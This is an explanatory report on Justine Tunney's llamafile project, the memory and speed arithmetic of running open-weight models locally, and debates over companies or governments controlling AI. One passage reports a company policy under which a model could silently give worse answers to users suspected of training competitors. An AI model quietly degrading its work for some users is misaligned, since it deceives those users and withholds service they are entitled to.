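# Justine Tunney's case for open-weight models and against centralized AI control

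## Who Justine Tunney is and what open-weight models are

Justine Tunney (born 1984) is an American programmer whose free software runs on many kinds of computer without installation. She wrote llamafile, a tool she began in 2023 with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It packs a language model and the program that runs it into a single file that people can download to a laptop and use offline. Llamafile depends on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Most people instead use AI through services such as ChatGPT, which keep the model on the company's servers. Tunney has argued, mostly through her software but also in posts and a talk, that people should be able to run AI themselves and stay in control of it.

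### Before llamafile

Tunney first drew public attention in 2011 as an organizer of Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against economic inequality. She registered its Twitter account that July. She joined Google as a software engineer in 2012, and in 2014 she petitioned the US government to hand its administration to the technology industry. Tunney writes in *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship* (2024) that she got her first AI job in 2015, and she mentions in an undated text on her website that she worked at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups. Her best-known project from those years, which was unrelated to AI, was an effort to fix open-source projects that relied on a library with a security hole. Starting in 2016, she and some 50 colleagues she had recruited found 2,600 such projects and sent repairs.

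She left Google in 2018 to write open-source software. Two years later she published the "actually portable executable", a file format that lets one program run unchanged on several operating systems. Cosmopolitan Libc, which builds on that format, is a C library, the set of basic routines that C programs need. Programmers can use it to build one file that runs on Windows, macOS, Linux and three other operating systems. She used it to make redbean, a web server in a single file.

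In 2023 Tunney volunteered on llama.cpp, a project Georgi Gerganov had started to run language models on ordinary computers. She writes that it suited systems programmers like her better than TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, whose design she had never liked. She and another developer made model files load faster. By her own account, she also wrote several of the project's core routines, including the one that multiplies matrices on a computer's main processor.

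### Weights, inference and degrees of openness

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on when developers should release weights, describes them as the basic parameters that determine a model's behavior. The weights are set during training, which is very expensive. Running the trained model to get output is called inference, and it is cheaper. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and performs inference there, which lets the developer sell access without giving the model away. A model is open-weight if the developer posts the weights for download, so that anyone with enough computer memory can run it.

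"Open source" is a more contested label. An international policy report that Nottingham quotes in *open-source / open-weight distinction* says open-weight models can be open source only if an open-source license covers them. Many do not qualify. When Google released the weights of Gemma 2 in 2024, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the model openly licensed but "definitely not open source". Others also want the training data and training code, since the weights alone are not enough to study how a model was made. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, says OLMo 3 meets this stricter test and the Chinese open-weight models do not. "Fully open-source" here means meeting the stricter test. OLMo 3 is also open-weight, because anyone can download it.

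A legal-aid office that wants a model to summarize the letters its clients bring in could choose ChatGPT, Qwen 3.8 27B or OLMo 3. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion weights, and the Chinese company Alibaba released it in 2026 under the permissive Apache 2 license. Willison considers it a good size for a reasonably powerful laptop.

| | ChatGPT (closed) | Qwen 3.8 27B (open-weight) | OLMo 3 (fully open-source) |
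|---|---|---|---|
| What the office can inspect | Its own requests and the answers | The weights, and how the model responds under fixed conditions | The weights, the training data and the training code |
| What it can change | Its instructions, and any settings the company offers | The weights themselves, through further training | The weights, or the training recipe if it can pay for the computing |
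| What it keeps if the maker withdraws the model | Old summaries | A working copy | A working copy and the materials for training another |

The first row matters because someone who reaches a model through a company's servers cannot confirm that it is the same model as yesterday. Styler, a linguist at the University of California San Diego, makes this complaint, and he does not regard experiments on such models as reproducible science. Similarly, if the office is using a company's servers and its summaries get worse in March, its staff cannot tell whether the model or the letters changed. If the model is a file on the office's own disk, it stays the same from February to March unless somebody in the office alters it.

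Users can adapt open weights to almost anything, from a customer-service bot to an automated cyberattack, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and copies spread quickly once a developer has released a model. Withdrawing it later therefore has little effect. If Alibaba took down its download page, the office would go on summarizing letters, though it would get no more corrections or updates from the company.

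The office gives up some quality, and estimates of how much vary. Transformer put the best open-weight models about 15% behind closed ones in performance. Mozilla, which promotes open models and so has an interest in the answer, put the gap at 3% in its first *State of Open Source AI* report in 2026. Such percentages depend heavily on which tests are included. The time lag is easier to interpret, and *Beyond the Binary* puts it at only a few months.

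### llamafile, 2023 to 2026

Before llamafile existed, Mozilla had paid for Tunney's work on the third version of Cosmopolitan through a program for outside developers. That version came out in October 2023, and llamafile, which combined Cosmopolitan with llama.cpp, followed a month later. *Introducing llamafile* (Hood and Tunney, 2023) gave the example of a 4-gigabyte file of weights that a user could turn into a program for six operating systems. Tunney and Stephen Hood, who led Mozilla's open-source AI work, wanted to make models easier to share. They also wanted a given set of weights to stay usable, and behave the same way, "forever", even as the formats for storing models changed.

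Willison wrote on the day of the release that llamafile was probably the best way to get started with language models on one's own computer. By April 2024 it was one of Mozilla's three most-favorited projects on GitHub, according to Mozilla's *Llamafile's progress, four months in* (2024). By then, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, also let visitors search for llamafiles as a separate file type. Tunney kept up with new models. Llamafiles of Meta's Llama 3 appeared within a day of the model's release, and in July 2024 she packaged the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, then the highest-ranked open-weight model on a popular leaderboard.

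In 2025 she went back to Google, this time to improve the performance of the company's AI chips for its Gemini models. Her colleagues at Mozilla also moved on because, as Tunney writes in *Social Animus* (2026), "we thought the llamafile project failed". That autumn Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla set up to work on trustworthy AI, took over the code. In its announcement, *llamafile Returns*, Mozilla.ai acknowledged that the software needed refactoring and had not kept up with llama.cpp's newer features, and asked users why they had stayed or left. One skeptical commenter on Hacker News thought people had moved on from llamafile and noted that the announcement included no new code.

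By May 2026 Tunney had left Google and was working independently on Cosmopolitan again. She is relaxed about what the new team does with llamafile because later mistakes can't break the llamafiles already in circulation, which contain everything they need to run.

### What she has said, and where

Tunney says people should be able to run the most capable models they can on hardware they own, with total control over them and no expiration date. She objects to what she sees as OpenAI's ambition to dominate the entire economy. She does not oppose AI itself, and ends her 2024 post on authorship with the sentence "If AI makes a better world possible, we must build it."

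These views come from only a few places. The fullest source is her website, justine.lol, where she lists 21 posts, nearly all about code, on topics such as faster locks, a tiny Lisp interpreter, and how to speed up llama.cpp. The only post whose title concerns the conduct of AI companies is *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship*. In it, she mainly complains about credit, writing that companies train models on her programs and that the models then cannot identify what she wrote. Her strongest statement about control is in *Social Animus*, a mostly personal piece from May 2026, where she says that llamafile gives users more assurance of control than any other AI platform.

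Tunney also spoke with Hood at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a developers' conference in San Francisco, in a talk titled *Llamafile* (Hood and Tunney, 2024). Hood made the political argument. He recalled how close one company had come to controlling the early web, and warned that a few large firms might now come to control machine intelligence. He also argued for privacy. Tunney talked mainly about engineering, but also raised points of principle. She asked whether software deserves the name open source if it spends most of its running time inside "a proprietary blob", by which she meant the 500-megabyte NVIDIA library that many projects shipped. She said she cared about intelligence rather than speed, and that cheap memory had let her run the largest open models on her own workstation if she was willing to wait. She also told the audience that individuals were making a big difference.

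The rest of her public record is thinner. She posts on X as @JustineTunney. *llamafile v0.8.13 (and whisperfile)* (Willison, 2024) and earlier posts cite messages of hers from X that are all release notes, one for Gemma 2 in July 2024 and others for a speech-to-text tool that August. On Hacker News and GitHub she is "jart". She calls Hacker News her favorite place on the web, and when Mozilla.ai took over llamafile, she welcomed the news there in a single sentence, which the site frontpage reproduces. Her GitHub record consists of code and technical discussion about it.

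In these posts, comments and talks, Tunney gives no view on licensing regimes or on whether some weights are too dangerous to release. The closest she comes is a passage in *Social Animus* on Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humanity and suffered for it. She takes the myth to show that groups always suffer unfairly for gaining knowledge that others think they should not have. She does not mention models or laws there, and her other example is a film about schoolchildren whose calculus results the examiners refused to believe. It is reasonable to guess from this that she would dislike a law restricting open weights, but she does not say so. The warning that a handful of companies will dominate AI unless open source offers a way out comes from Hood, writing for Mozilla in *llamafile*, not from Tunney.

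### How many people use llamafile

Tunney's chief evidence for her influence is a figure from Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google now owns. Wiz examines the rented servers on which organizations run their software and publishes totals. According to Tunney, its 2025 report found llamafile in use at a third of organizations (32% in her undated text), ahead of llama.cpp, TensorFlow, Anthropic's software kit for developers and Ollama, another program for running local models.

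The 32% figure has some outside support, but it is less clear what it is a percentage of. Protect AI's *Balancing Velocity and Vulnerability with llamafile* (2025), a post by a security vendor, cites the figure from the same report and describes it as a share of "self-hosted AI development". Wiz's own summaries, *The State of AI in the Cloud 2025* (2025) and *Key Takeaways from the 2025 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2025), give no figure for llamafile. Wiz did find that 75% of organizations hosted AI models themselves. If the 32% refers to that group, llamafile was present at roughly 24% of all organizations (0.32 × 0.75), which is still a lot for a project whose makers thought it had failed.

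An organization may also have a llamafile without having chosen it. According to Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), 68% of organizations that host their own models got at least some of them bundled inside other companies' software, and 18% got all of them that way. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Wiz draws its figures from anonymized configuration data and an inventory of AI components, and regards them as lower bounds. A survey of this type could easily pick up a llamafile that arrived inside another product. The 68% covers all models, a year later, so this is only suggestive. But bundling would help explain why llamafile had hundreds of thousands of downloads from Hugging Face while hardly anybody turned up on its issue tracker, which puzzled Mozilla at the time. Tunney's explanation is that the code had few bugs to report, and both explanations could be true.

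Wiz counts organizations with cloud accounts, but when Tunney and Hood talked about local AI, they mostly had in mind individuals with laptops. The evidence on individual use is patchier. Mozilla's *Llamafile* project page on GitHub shows 25,500 stars, which are bookmarks, and 1,500 forks, which are copies developers made to change the code. The project's chat channel has 128 members.

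## What a person needs to run and keep a model

The number of people who could run AI at home depends first on memory. A computer running a typical model reads nearly all the weights again for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. The weights need to be in working memory, or RAM, because reading them from disk is much slower. In early 2023, llama.cpp made poor use of people's RAM, and Tunney began her work on the project with that problem.

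### Fitting a model into memory

The original llama.cpp read a model file piece by piece and copied it into memory it had set aside. The operating system kept its own copy in case a program read the file again, so the same weights could take up memory twice. When memory ran short, the system discarded its copy, and the next launch had to read the whole file from disk.

llama.cpp loads model weights with mmap(), a function that operating systems already used to start programs. It makes a file on disk appear at an address in memory without creating a second copy. Justine Tunney reported in an April 2023 post that this let llama.cpp load Meta's LLaMA models 100 times faster, using half as much memory. The speedup matters most to people who restart the program often, because the weights are then still in RAM. The first load after the computer is switched on still has to read them from disk.

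A first attempt gained only 18%, because it put mmap() underneath the old loading code, which still copied the weights. Avoiding the copy required storing the weights on disk exactly as the running program needed them in memory. Tunney used a hack she called "an abomination" to show that this was worth the trouble. She replaced the program's memory allocator so that everything the program built while loading ended up in a file, which the next launch could map directly into memory.

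Tunney gives much of the credit to others. A developer known as Slaren wrote the first mmap() code that the project adopted. It worked for the smallest LLaMA model, whose file already had a suitable layout. Another volunteer, oKatanaaa, did the most to work out the Windows equivalent. Tunney contributed the new file format for the larger models. Meta had split those models' weights across several files, some by row and some by column, and her converter joined them into one.

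None of this makes the weights themselves smaller. Their size follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common format for released models, 7 billion weights take up 14 GB. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 3.5 GB, and a model with 65 billion weights takes up 32.5 GB. The 4-bit files in Tunney's post are somewhat larger. Her listing gives 3.9 and 38 GB in binary gigabytes, which are 7% bigger than standard ones, so the files use about 4.8 and 5.0 bits per weight. The extra bits are mostly scaling factors. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the file also stores a factor for each small group of weights that stretches those values to the right range. One 32-bit factor for every 32 weights, for example, adds one bit per weight.

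Five bits is therefore a fair working figure, and at that size the largest models have far outgrown home computers. In 2024 Mozilla's *Llamafile v0.8.14* described Llama 3.1 405B as a "frontier model" that people could run at home with enough RAM. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released a model with 1 trillion weights (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). That December the Chinese company MiniMax announced one with 2.74 trillion (Local Model Watch, *MiniMax-M4*, 2026).

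| Model | Weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 5 bits | Size at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 17 GB | 7 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 253 GB | 101 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 625 GB | 250 GB |
| MiniMax-M4 | 2.74 trillion | 5,480 GB | 1,713 GB | 685 GB |

The workstation Tunney described in her 2024 talk had 512 GB of RAM, which had cost her about as much as a graphics card. At five bits per weight, that machine could hold two copies of Llama 3.1 405B, but not the newer Mistral Large 4 or MiniMax-M4. Mistral Large 4 would fit at two bits, with a greater loss of accuracy, but MiniMax-M4 would still be too large.

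Prices for such machines are hard to establish. *Open-Weight LLM Showdown* (2026), on the anonymous website Intelligibberish, suggested a Mac Studio costing more than $8,000 for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights. It put the 4-bit weights at around 200 GB, which must be wrong, because 744 billion weights at 4 bits each take up 372 GB. A buyer would need more memory than the site assumed and would probably pay more.

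A laptop with 32 GB of memory can realistically run the 17 GB version of Qwen 3.8 27B, and people can compress models of that size further. Mozilla.ai's *llamafile v0.10.5* describes Ternary Bonsai 27B, a build of an earlier Qwen model compressed so that every weight is −1, 0 or +1. Each weight needs only about 1.58 bits, so the whole model takes up about 6 GB. Mozilla.ai says it keeps most of the original's quality.

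### Running it on ordinary hardware

Someone whose computer has enough memory still needs software that runs on it. Tunney's solution was a file that different operating systems interpret differently. Windows treats a llamafile as a Windows program, while macOS, Linux and the other systems treat it as a shell script, a list of commands in plain text. The script extracts a tiny loader, which maps the real program into memory. The program then opens the llamafile again and maps the weights into memory with mmap(). According to *Technical details*, a page of the llamafile documentation, each file holds two builds of llama.cpp, one for Intel and AMD processors and one for the ARM processors in newer Macs and the Raspberry Pi, a small and very cheap computer.

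Windows cannot run programs larger than 4 GB, so on Windows the single file can hold only about 6.4 billion weights at five bits per weight. Windows users who want a bigger model have to download the program and the weights separately, according to llamafile's project page. This is still fairly easy, but less simple than the single file that made llamafile attractive.

Graphics processors (GPUs) are very good at the arithmetic in language models, but programs usually reached NVIDIA's GPUs through cuBLAS, the 500 MB proprietary library that Tunney disliked. She and two volunteers, whom Mozilla names as ahgamut and mrdomino, replaced it with tinyBLAS, an open-source library that supports AMD's GPUs as well as NVIDIA's and needs only the graphics driver on Windows. According to the llamafile release notes, tinyBLAS was slower, so llamafile built a faster module whenever it found NVIDIA's or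 AMD's developer tools on a machine. According to the documentation's *Supported Systems* page, GPU support in the current series should be treated as "best-effort" for AMD and on Windows, and llamafile silently falls back to the main processor (CPU) if it can't set up the GPU.

Tunney and Hood were more interested in CPUs than GPUs. Hood argued in their talk that GPUs are expensive, hard to get and use a lot of power, while the world is already full of CPUs. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so Tunney tried to speed that up.

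To get each number in the product of two matrices, a computer multiplies the entries in one row of the first by the matching entries in one column of the second and adds up the results. The obvious program has two outer loops, which choose the row and the column, and an inner loop that computes the sum. Programmers often "unroll" a loop by writing out several of its steps to run together. Tunney unrolled the outer loops and advised against unrolling the inner one, since computers generally do that on their own.

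Suppose the program calculates a 4-by-4 block of results together. At each step it fetches four entries from each matrix and combines them in 16 multiplications. Calculating the 16 results separately would take 32 fetches instead of eight for the same multiplications, so working in blocks lets the processor spend less time fetching and more time calculating. Tunney wrote 84 routines for matrix multiplication and made the processor's cores work in lockstep, an idea she took from NVIDIA's programming tools.

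Hood told the audience that these changes made llamafile 30% to 500% faster, depending on the processor, the model and the weights. According to the notes published with Hood and Tunney's talk, that range applies to reading a prompt on a CPU with 16-bit or 8-bit weights, compared with llama.cpp. In a message accompanying the code she contributed to llama.cpp, Tunney gives the example of a fast Intel desktop processor, on which reading speed for a 215-token prompt rose from 13 to 52 tokens per second. That cuts the wait from about 17 seconds to 4. Some of the gain came from no longer using the chip's slower "efficiency" cores by default.

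Writing as jart (2024), Tunney said she had managed to speed up only the simpler quantization formats with her method. She hoped that Iwan Kawrakow, who invented several of the more complex ones, would design a new format to suit it. Kawrakow then sped up the quantized formats in llamafile himself. He later compared llama.cpp with his own code in *July 2024* (2024), and credited tinyBLAS with keeping llama.cpp at most 25% slower on three common formats. This is good evidence for Tunney's work because Kawrakow is an expert and was measuring a competitor to his own code.

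Faster reading helps with the tasks Tunney had in mind. She called llamafile a "word-crunching machine" and said she liked it for summarizing. The legal-aid office's computer might read a thousand tokens of a client's letter to write a hundred.

Writing is harder to speed up. When a model reads, the computer can process the whole prompt in one pass, as yaap (2024), in *Portable LLMs with llamafile*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, points out. It can fetch a weight once and use it for many tokens. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the computer has to fetch the weights again every time. The calculations are quick, and the processor mostly waits for memory. This sets a ceiling:

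tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. The blogger ideasfixer (2026) tested several models on a mini PC with a bandwidth of about 50 GB per second. One model had 14 billion weights, which took up nearly 9 GB at five bits each. Reading all of them for every token would limit the model to 5.7 tokens per second, and its measured speed was 3.1.

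Because of this limit, hardware that does arithmetic much faster may write only a little faster, or even slower. In *Llama-bench on some consumer-grade AI hardware*, Majid compared NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer made for AI, with a four-year-old Mac Studio. The NVIDIA machine read prompts three times as fast (3,634 tokens per second against 1,173), but the Mac, which has faster memory, wrote faster (70 against 59). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, expected a MacBook to be only about 20 times slower than a data-center GPU, because the GPU had about 200 times the computing power but only 20 times the bandwidth. Better code can't do much about bandwidth either. Tunney doubled the speed of some models on large processors, as Larabel (2024) reported in *Llamafile 0.8.5 Delivers Greater Performance*, but those models were tiny.

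Mixture-of-experts models have helped most. They divide their weights into many groups, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. On the same mini PC, a model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active at a time, wrote 12 tokens per second, almost four times the speed of the 14-billion model. The new llamafile can run Laguna-S-2.1, a coding model with 118 billion weights and 8 billion active. Mozilla.ai says a quantized copy "fits in consumer memory", though at five bits per weight it needs 74 GB, far more than most laptops have.

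Some hobbyists avoid the memory problem by leaving most of the experts on disk. According to *Your SSD Is the New GPU*, a newsletter article, Dan Woods ran a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of RAM. His program kept 5.5 GB in memory, fetched the rest from disk as needed, and generated 4.4 tokens per second. A developer called avlp12 linked two machines to run Kimi K3, another very large Chinese model, at about 8 tokens per second. For comparison, Willison got about 25 tokens per second from a Qwen model on his computer in April 2026.

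Tunney doesn't mind a wait if a bigger model gives her a better answer. This makes sense for work that can run overnight, but the waits have grown along with the models. MiniMax-M4 uses 66 billion weights for each token, or 41 GB at five bits per weight. Even if the model fit in memory with a bandwidth of 50 GB per second, it would take at least 14 minutes to write a thousand tokens.

### Keeping it private and usable

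When Mozilla launched llamafile, Stephen Hood wrote that people who use a cloud service have to ask who is "listening" to their conversations and what will happen to their data. With a local model, nobody else sees the questions or the answers. For the legal-aid office, whose clients write about debts and evictions, this privacy is probably the strongest reason to run a model itself. The staff can easily test it by unplugging the network cable and continuing to use the model. But the protection lasts only while the work stays on the machine. *llamafile Reloaded*, Mozilla.ai's announcement of the rebuilt program, lists new features including tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. If the office connects its model to a web search, parts of a client's letter could end up in the search company's records.

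Hood's other argument was that llamafiles would last. Borrowing an image from Willison, he wrote that someone could lock one in a safe and still use it after a zombie apocalypse. Tunney makes a stronger claim in *Social Animus*, where she promises not only total control but also that the software will "behave precisely and predictably" in users' businesses forever. In the undated text on her website, she compares llamafile to Ruffle, which preserves old Flash animations, and hopes people will be able to talk to old language models just as they can still play Apple II games.

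Users do have total control in the sense that they can copy, alter or delete the model, but they can't always predict its output. Llamafile uses different arithmetic routines on different processors, and small rounding differences can occasionally change a word. Mozilla's *Releases* page says that version 0.7 made the results of tinyBLAS consistent with cuBLAS, which implies that they differed before. Even a model that never changes can make an unexpected mistake when a client sends an unusual letter.

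Whether a llamafile runs "forever" also depends on the operating system and hardware it runs on. The current llamafile supports OpenBSD, one of its six operating systems, only from version 7.0 to 7.4. The latest version of NVIDIA's tools no longer supports several older generations of graphics cards. Apple II games and Flash animations, which Tunney uses as comparisons, survive because later programmers wrote emulators for them, and somebody could do the same for llamafiles. Even without an emulator, the weights would probably survive, because the llamafile stores them as an ordinary uncompressed zip archive that other programs can open.

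A bigger practical difficulty is that people also want new models, which an old llamafile often can't load because its copy of llama.cpp doesn't support their design. This happened with Bonsai and Laguna. Mozilla.ai rebuilt llamafile in March 2026 to make it easier to keep up with llama.cpp, but the new version still lacked some of the old features when it came out.

The rebuild also made llamafile slower, according to Tunney. She says Mozilla's team reported that mixture-of-experts models ran 15 times slower, which she attributes to the standard llama.cpp code lacking the optimizations she and Kawrakow had added to llamafile. At that rate, a letter that used to take 20 seconds to generate would take five minutes. Mozilla.ai still offers the old versions for download, so users can keep the old speed. But anyone who wants to run new models at a good speed, even at home, depends on programmers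 to keep updating the software.

Hood also claimed that open source would let people look inside the "black box" of AI, and that people who can fully inspect a technology can understand, change and control it. This is much truer of llamafile's code than of the weights. A programmer can read the code line by line but can't tell from 27 billion unlabeled numbers why a summary left out a court date. The office's staff could change a sentence in the letter, run the model again under the same settings and see whether the date appears. This experiment is useful, and easier with a local model, but it falls far short of giving them an understanding of the model.

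Most users also can't retrain a model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe, the account of what went into training. Unless the office had chosen OLMo 3, it couldn't search the training data for the source of a mistake, let alone remove that source and retrain. A model it kept from 2026 would also contain nothing about a housing law passed in 2028, so someone would have to paste the text into the prompt.

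## Whether a few companies or governments should control AI

Anyone who keeps a working copy of a model no longer needs its maker's permission to use it. Tunney and other advocates of open weights think this matters for society as a whole, because they worry about what a few companies or governments could do if they held the only copies. Tunney has never set out the argument step by step, but she and others have between them asserted four premises:

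1. AI is becoming a general means of learning and working. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), compares it to railroads, oil and electricity. Tunney (2023), in *Bash One-Liner for Summarizing URLs*, calls the ability to automate machines "the foundation of all power in tech".
2. Whoever runs the only copies decides who may use them and what they will say. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues this at length.
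3. That power is liable to abuse, or is objectionable even if nobody abuses it. Howard predicts abuse, as does Stephen Hood with his comparison to the early browser monopoly. Konwinski objects to the power itself.
4. Open weights that people can run cheaply take much of the power away. Tunney wrote that llamafile gives people power over AI that "no one can ever take" from them, and Mozilla used nearly the same words.

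Tunney added in her 2023 post that she was more excited about llamafile helping her get work done than about control.

### What the owner of the only copy can do

Howard argues that a company holding a model's weights has an advantage over customers who can only use its service. If everyone read and wrote through one such service, he says, its owner could shape what people believe and censor whatever it wanted. He also expects the advantage to grow, because companies can use their best models to build better ones.

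That is an extreme case, but smaller examples occurred in 2026. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Customers would have struggled to detect this themselves. Researchers objected that the company had not told its users, and Anthropic reversed the policy.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees but did not demand a general shutdown. According to The Next Web, checking every user's nationality was impractical. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all its customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access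 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Access later returned, but an American legal-aid office that relied on Fable 5 for summaries would have lost them because of an order aimed at other people. It could have kept working if it had the model's weights on its own disk.

Tunney extends the same worry to software when she complains about NVIDIA's "proprietary blob," a library that only NVIDIA can change. Even with the open replacement she helped write, users who want a fast graphics chip still have to buy one from NVIDIA or one of its few competitors.

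### Why people object to it

Howard argues from history that large differences in power have led to violence and to the subservience of whole societies. In their essay *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry about conflicts of interest. They expect AI assistants to become like butlers who hear every conversation and never forget, while secretly working for the company that supplies them.

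Konwinski grants that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people, but says "good intentions are not a governance system". He was bothered that Anthropic, in setting its policy, assumed the decision was its to make. Companies normally do get to decide how their products work, though few people would let a power company choose its customers by how they plan to use electricity. His objection is therefore convincing only if AI really is becoming as basic as electricity.

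Tunney's own objections are closer to a fear of dependence. In her 2024 post on authorship, she accuses OpenAI of wanting to "take literally everything" and leave people living on the "dole" of Sam Altman, its chief executive. She describes, without naming them, papers by its employees in which computers would interview people about what they want, and asks whether anyone would tell an adversary that. OpenAI has since faced strong competition, including from Chinese open-weight models, so Hood's fear of a few dominant companies now looks more realistic than her fear of a single one. Her Prometheus story fits Konwinski's objection better. In her version, the gods didn't think humans deserved to cook their food, and she resents that the gods got to decide.

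Most of the authorship post is about programmers losing credit for their work. Tunney describes open source as a gift economy, in which programmers give away work they could have charged for and earn respect because users see their names at the top of each file. When she asked Claude about her code, it took her for a political activist. She guesses that AI companies strip names from their training data as personal information. A blogger responding to her in *The thorny problem of authorship in a world of AI* found that models accurately described the blogger's own field of work, so the problem may be worse for programmers than for writers.

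She contrasts this with Google's early search engine, which gave people who shared knowledge influence by sending them visitors. AI companies collect the knowledge without crediting the people who shared it, and she notes that many website owners have responded by telling the companies not to crawl their sites. Open weights don't fix this, because a model that anyone can download may also have been trained on her code without her name, and a llamafile would preserve that omission forever. Tunney wants Claude to know and remember that she helped it, which only the company that trains Claude can arrange.

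### The 2014 petition

Ten years earlier, Tunney had wanted to give a technology company far more power. On March 19, 2014, while working at Google, she petitioned the US government to retire all its employees on full pensions, transfer administrative authority to the technology industry and appoint Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, "CEO of America". She called Google "a benevolent corporation" and spoke of "regime change", according to The Independent's *Occupy Wall Street leader calls for Google's Eric Schmidt to be made …*. TechZone360's *Could, Should Eric Schmidt Become CEO of America?* (2014) reported that the petition had 29 signatures five days later.

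It is hard to tell how serious she was. Vice treated the petition as a stunt but printed her explanation that she had spent years as an anarchist failing to overthrow corporate rule and would settle for "finding a better corporation". The Daily Dot reproduced a Twitter post in which she argued that the government was already a corporation.

Taken at face value, the petition conflicts with her later position. It would have put an unelected executive in charge of a country because he seemed benevolent, whereas the case for llamafile is that people shouldn't have to rely on anyone's benevolence. She has continued to admire organizations that give things away. In 2014 she praised Google for giving away "everything for free", and in 2024 she praised its early years. But a monopoly that gives things away can stop doing so, and llamafile protects its users if that happens.

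Tunney doesn't mention the petition in her later account of her politics, in the undated text on her website. She says there that critics accuse her of hating democracy because she once enjoyed the blog of Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace democratic government with rule by a chief executive. She asks how that could be true when the stated purpose of her Mozilla project was to "democratize AI", and adds that she named Cosmopolitan after cosmopolitan liberalism. This is only a partial answer, because a person could want everyone to have a technology without wanting everyone to have a vote. Still, her years of work on llamafile are better evidence of what she believes now than a petition that hardly anyone signed.

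### How much power open weights take away

Hood's comparison with browsers suggests that open models would have mixed results. Firefox helped end one company's hold on the web, but most people now use Google's Chrome, whose code is largely open source. Openness gave people alternatives but didn't stop another company from becoming dominant.

Critics expect something similar in AI because training remains expensive. In 2023 Howard and Schneier both put the cost of training a leading model at around $100 million, and Konwinski now puts it in the billions. Howard hoped that gamers might pool their graphics cards to train open models, but the large open-weight models of 2026 came from companies such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Mistral. A commenter in the forum thread *Opensource AI Must Win* calls running a free model at home "cultivated dependence upon centralized infrastructure".

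The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that he once opposed OpenAI's plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with a model could become a leading AI lab. He worries less now, because people can use open weights but can't build on them as a lab can. This limit also makes open weights less liberating, since a legal-aid office can adapt Qwen to its own letters but still has to wait for Alibaba to make the next version.

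Alibaba might not release a given model, since companies publish weights for their own reasons. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which came out in a lawsuit, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on home computers (Willison, 2026). He wanted to do this before a rival did, because he thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. A company that releases weights for such reasons may well stop when they no longer apply.

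Advocates of open models reply that a developer can't take back weights it has already released. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, counts this among the dangers of open models, but for people worried about concentrated power it is the main attraction. However, it protects only the abilities they already have. If closed models keep improving and open releases stop, an old copy gives its owner less independence every year.

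Even when everyone has the same weights, those with more computers benefit more. A company running 10,000 copies of a model gets as much work done in an hour as an office running one copy nonstop at the same speed does in nearly 14 months. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA sell the computing power or chips that people use to run open-weight models, so they can profit no matter who trains them. All three signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending these models.

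The reply about prices is stronger because it applies even to people who never download a model. The German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026 that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 rivaled Anthropic's Fable 5 on key tests at a fraction of the cost. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, the small remaining difference wasn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. A company selling closed models can't easily overcharge customers who have that choice. Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

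Competition among open models can also shrink. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, can't switch those adaptations off, but its choices about what to train and what the model should say now affect most of them.

Public funding could make open models less dependent on companies. Some publicly funded models exist, including EU-funded ones for European languages, though another commenter in the *Opensource AI Must Win* thread says most are well short of the frontier. Schneier and Sanders want the US government to develop its own models as a platform that anyone could build on. They don't think nonprofit projects can replace this, because donors and leaders change, and they cite OpenAI's abandonment of its nonprofit origins. Konwinski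 proposes a research commons that would share computing power among universities, companies and public institutions. He admits it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes having less money would push researchers toward methods the companies overlook.

A public program would also give power to a government, and the order to Anthropic shows how quickly governments can restrict access. Publishing the weights would limit that power, since officials couldn't take back the copies. But it wouldn't help against a model that a government keeps secret. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will train a more powerful model than its rivals and give it only to its army and security services, and releasing other models does little about that.

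### Open models that learn from closed ones

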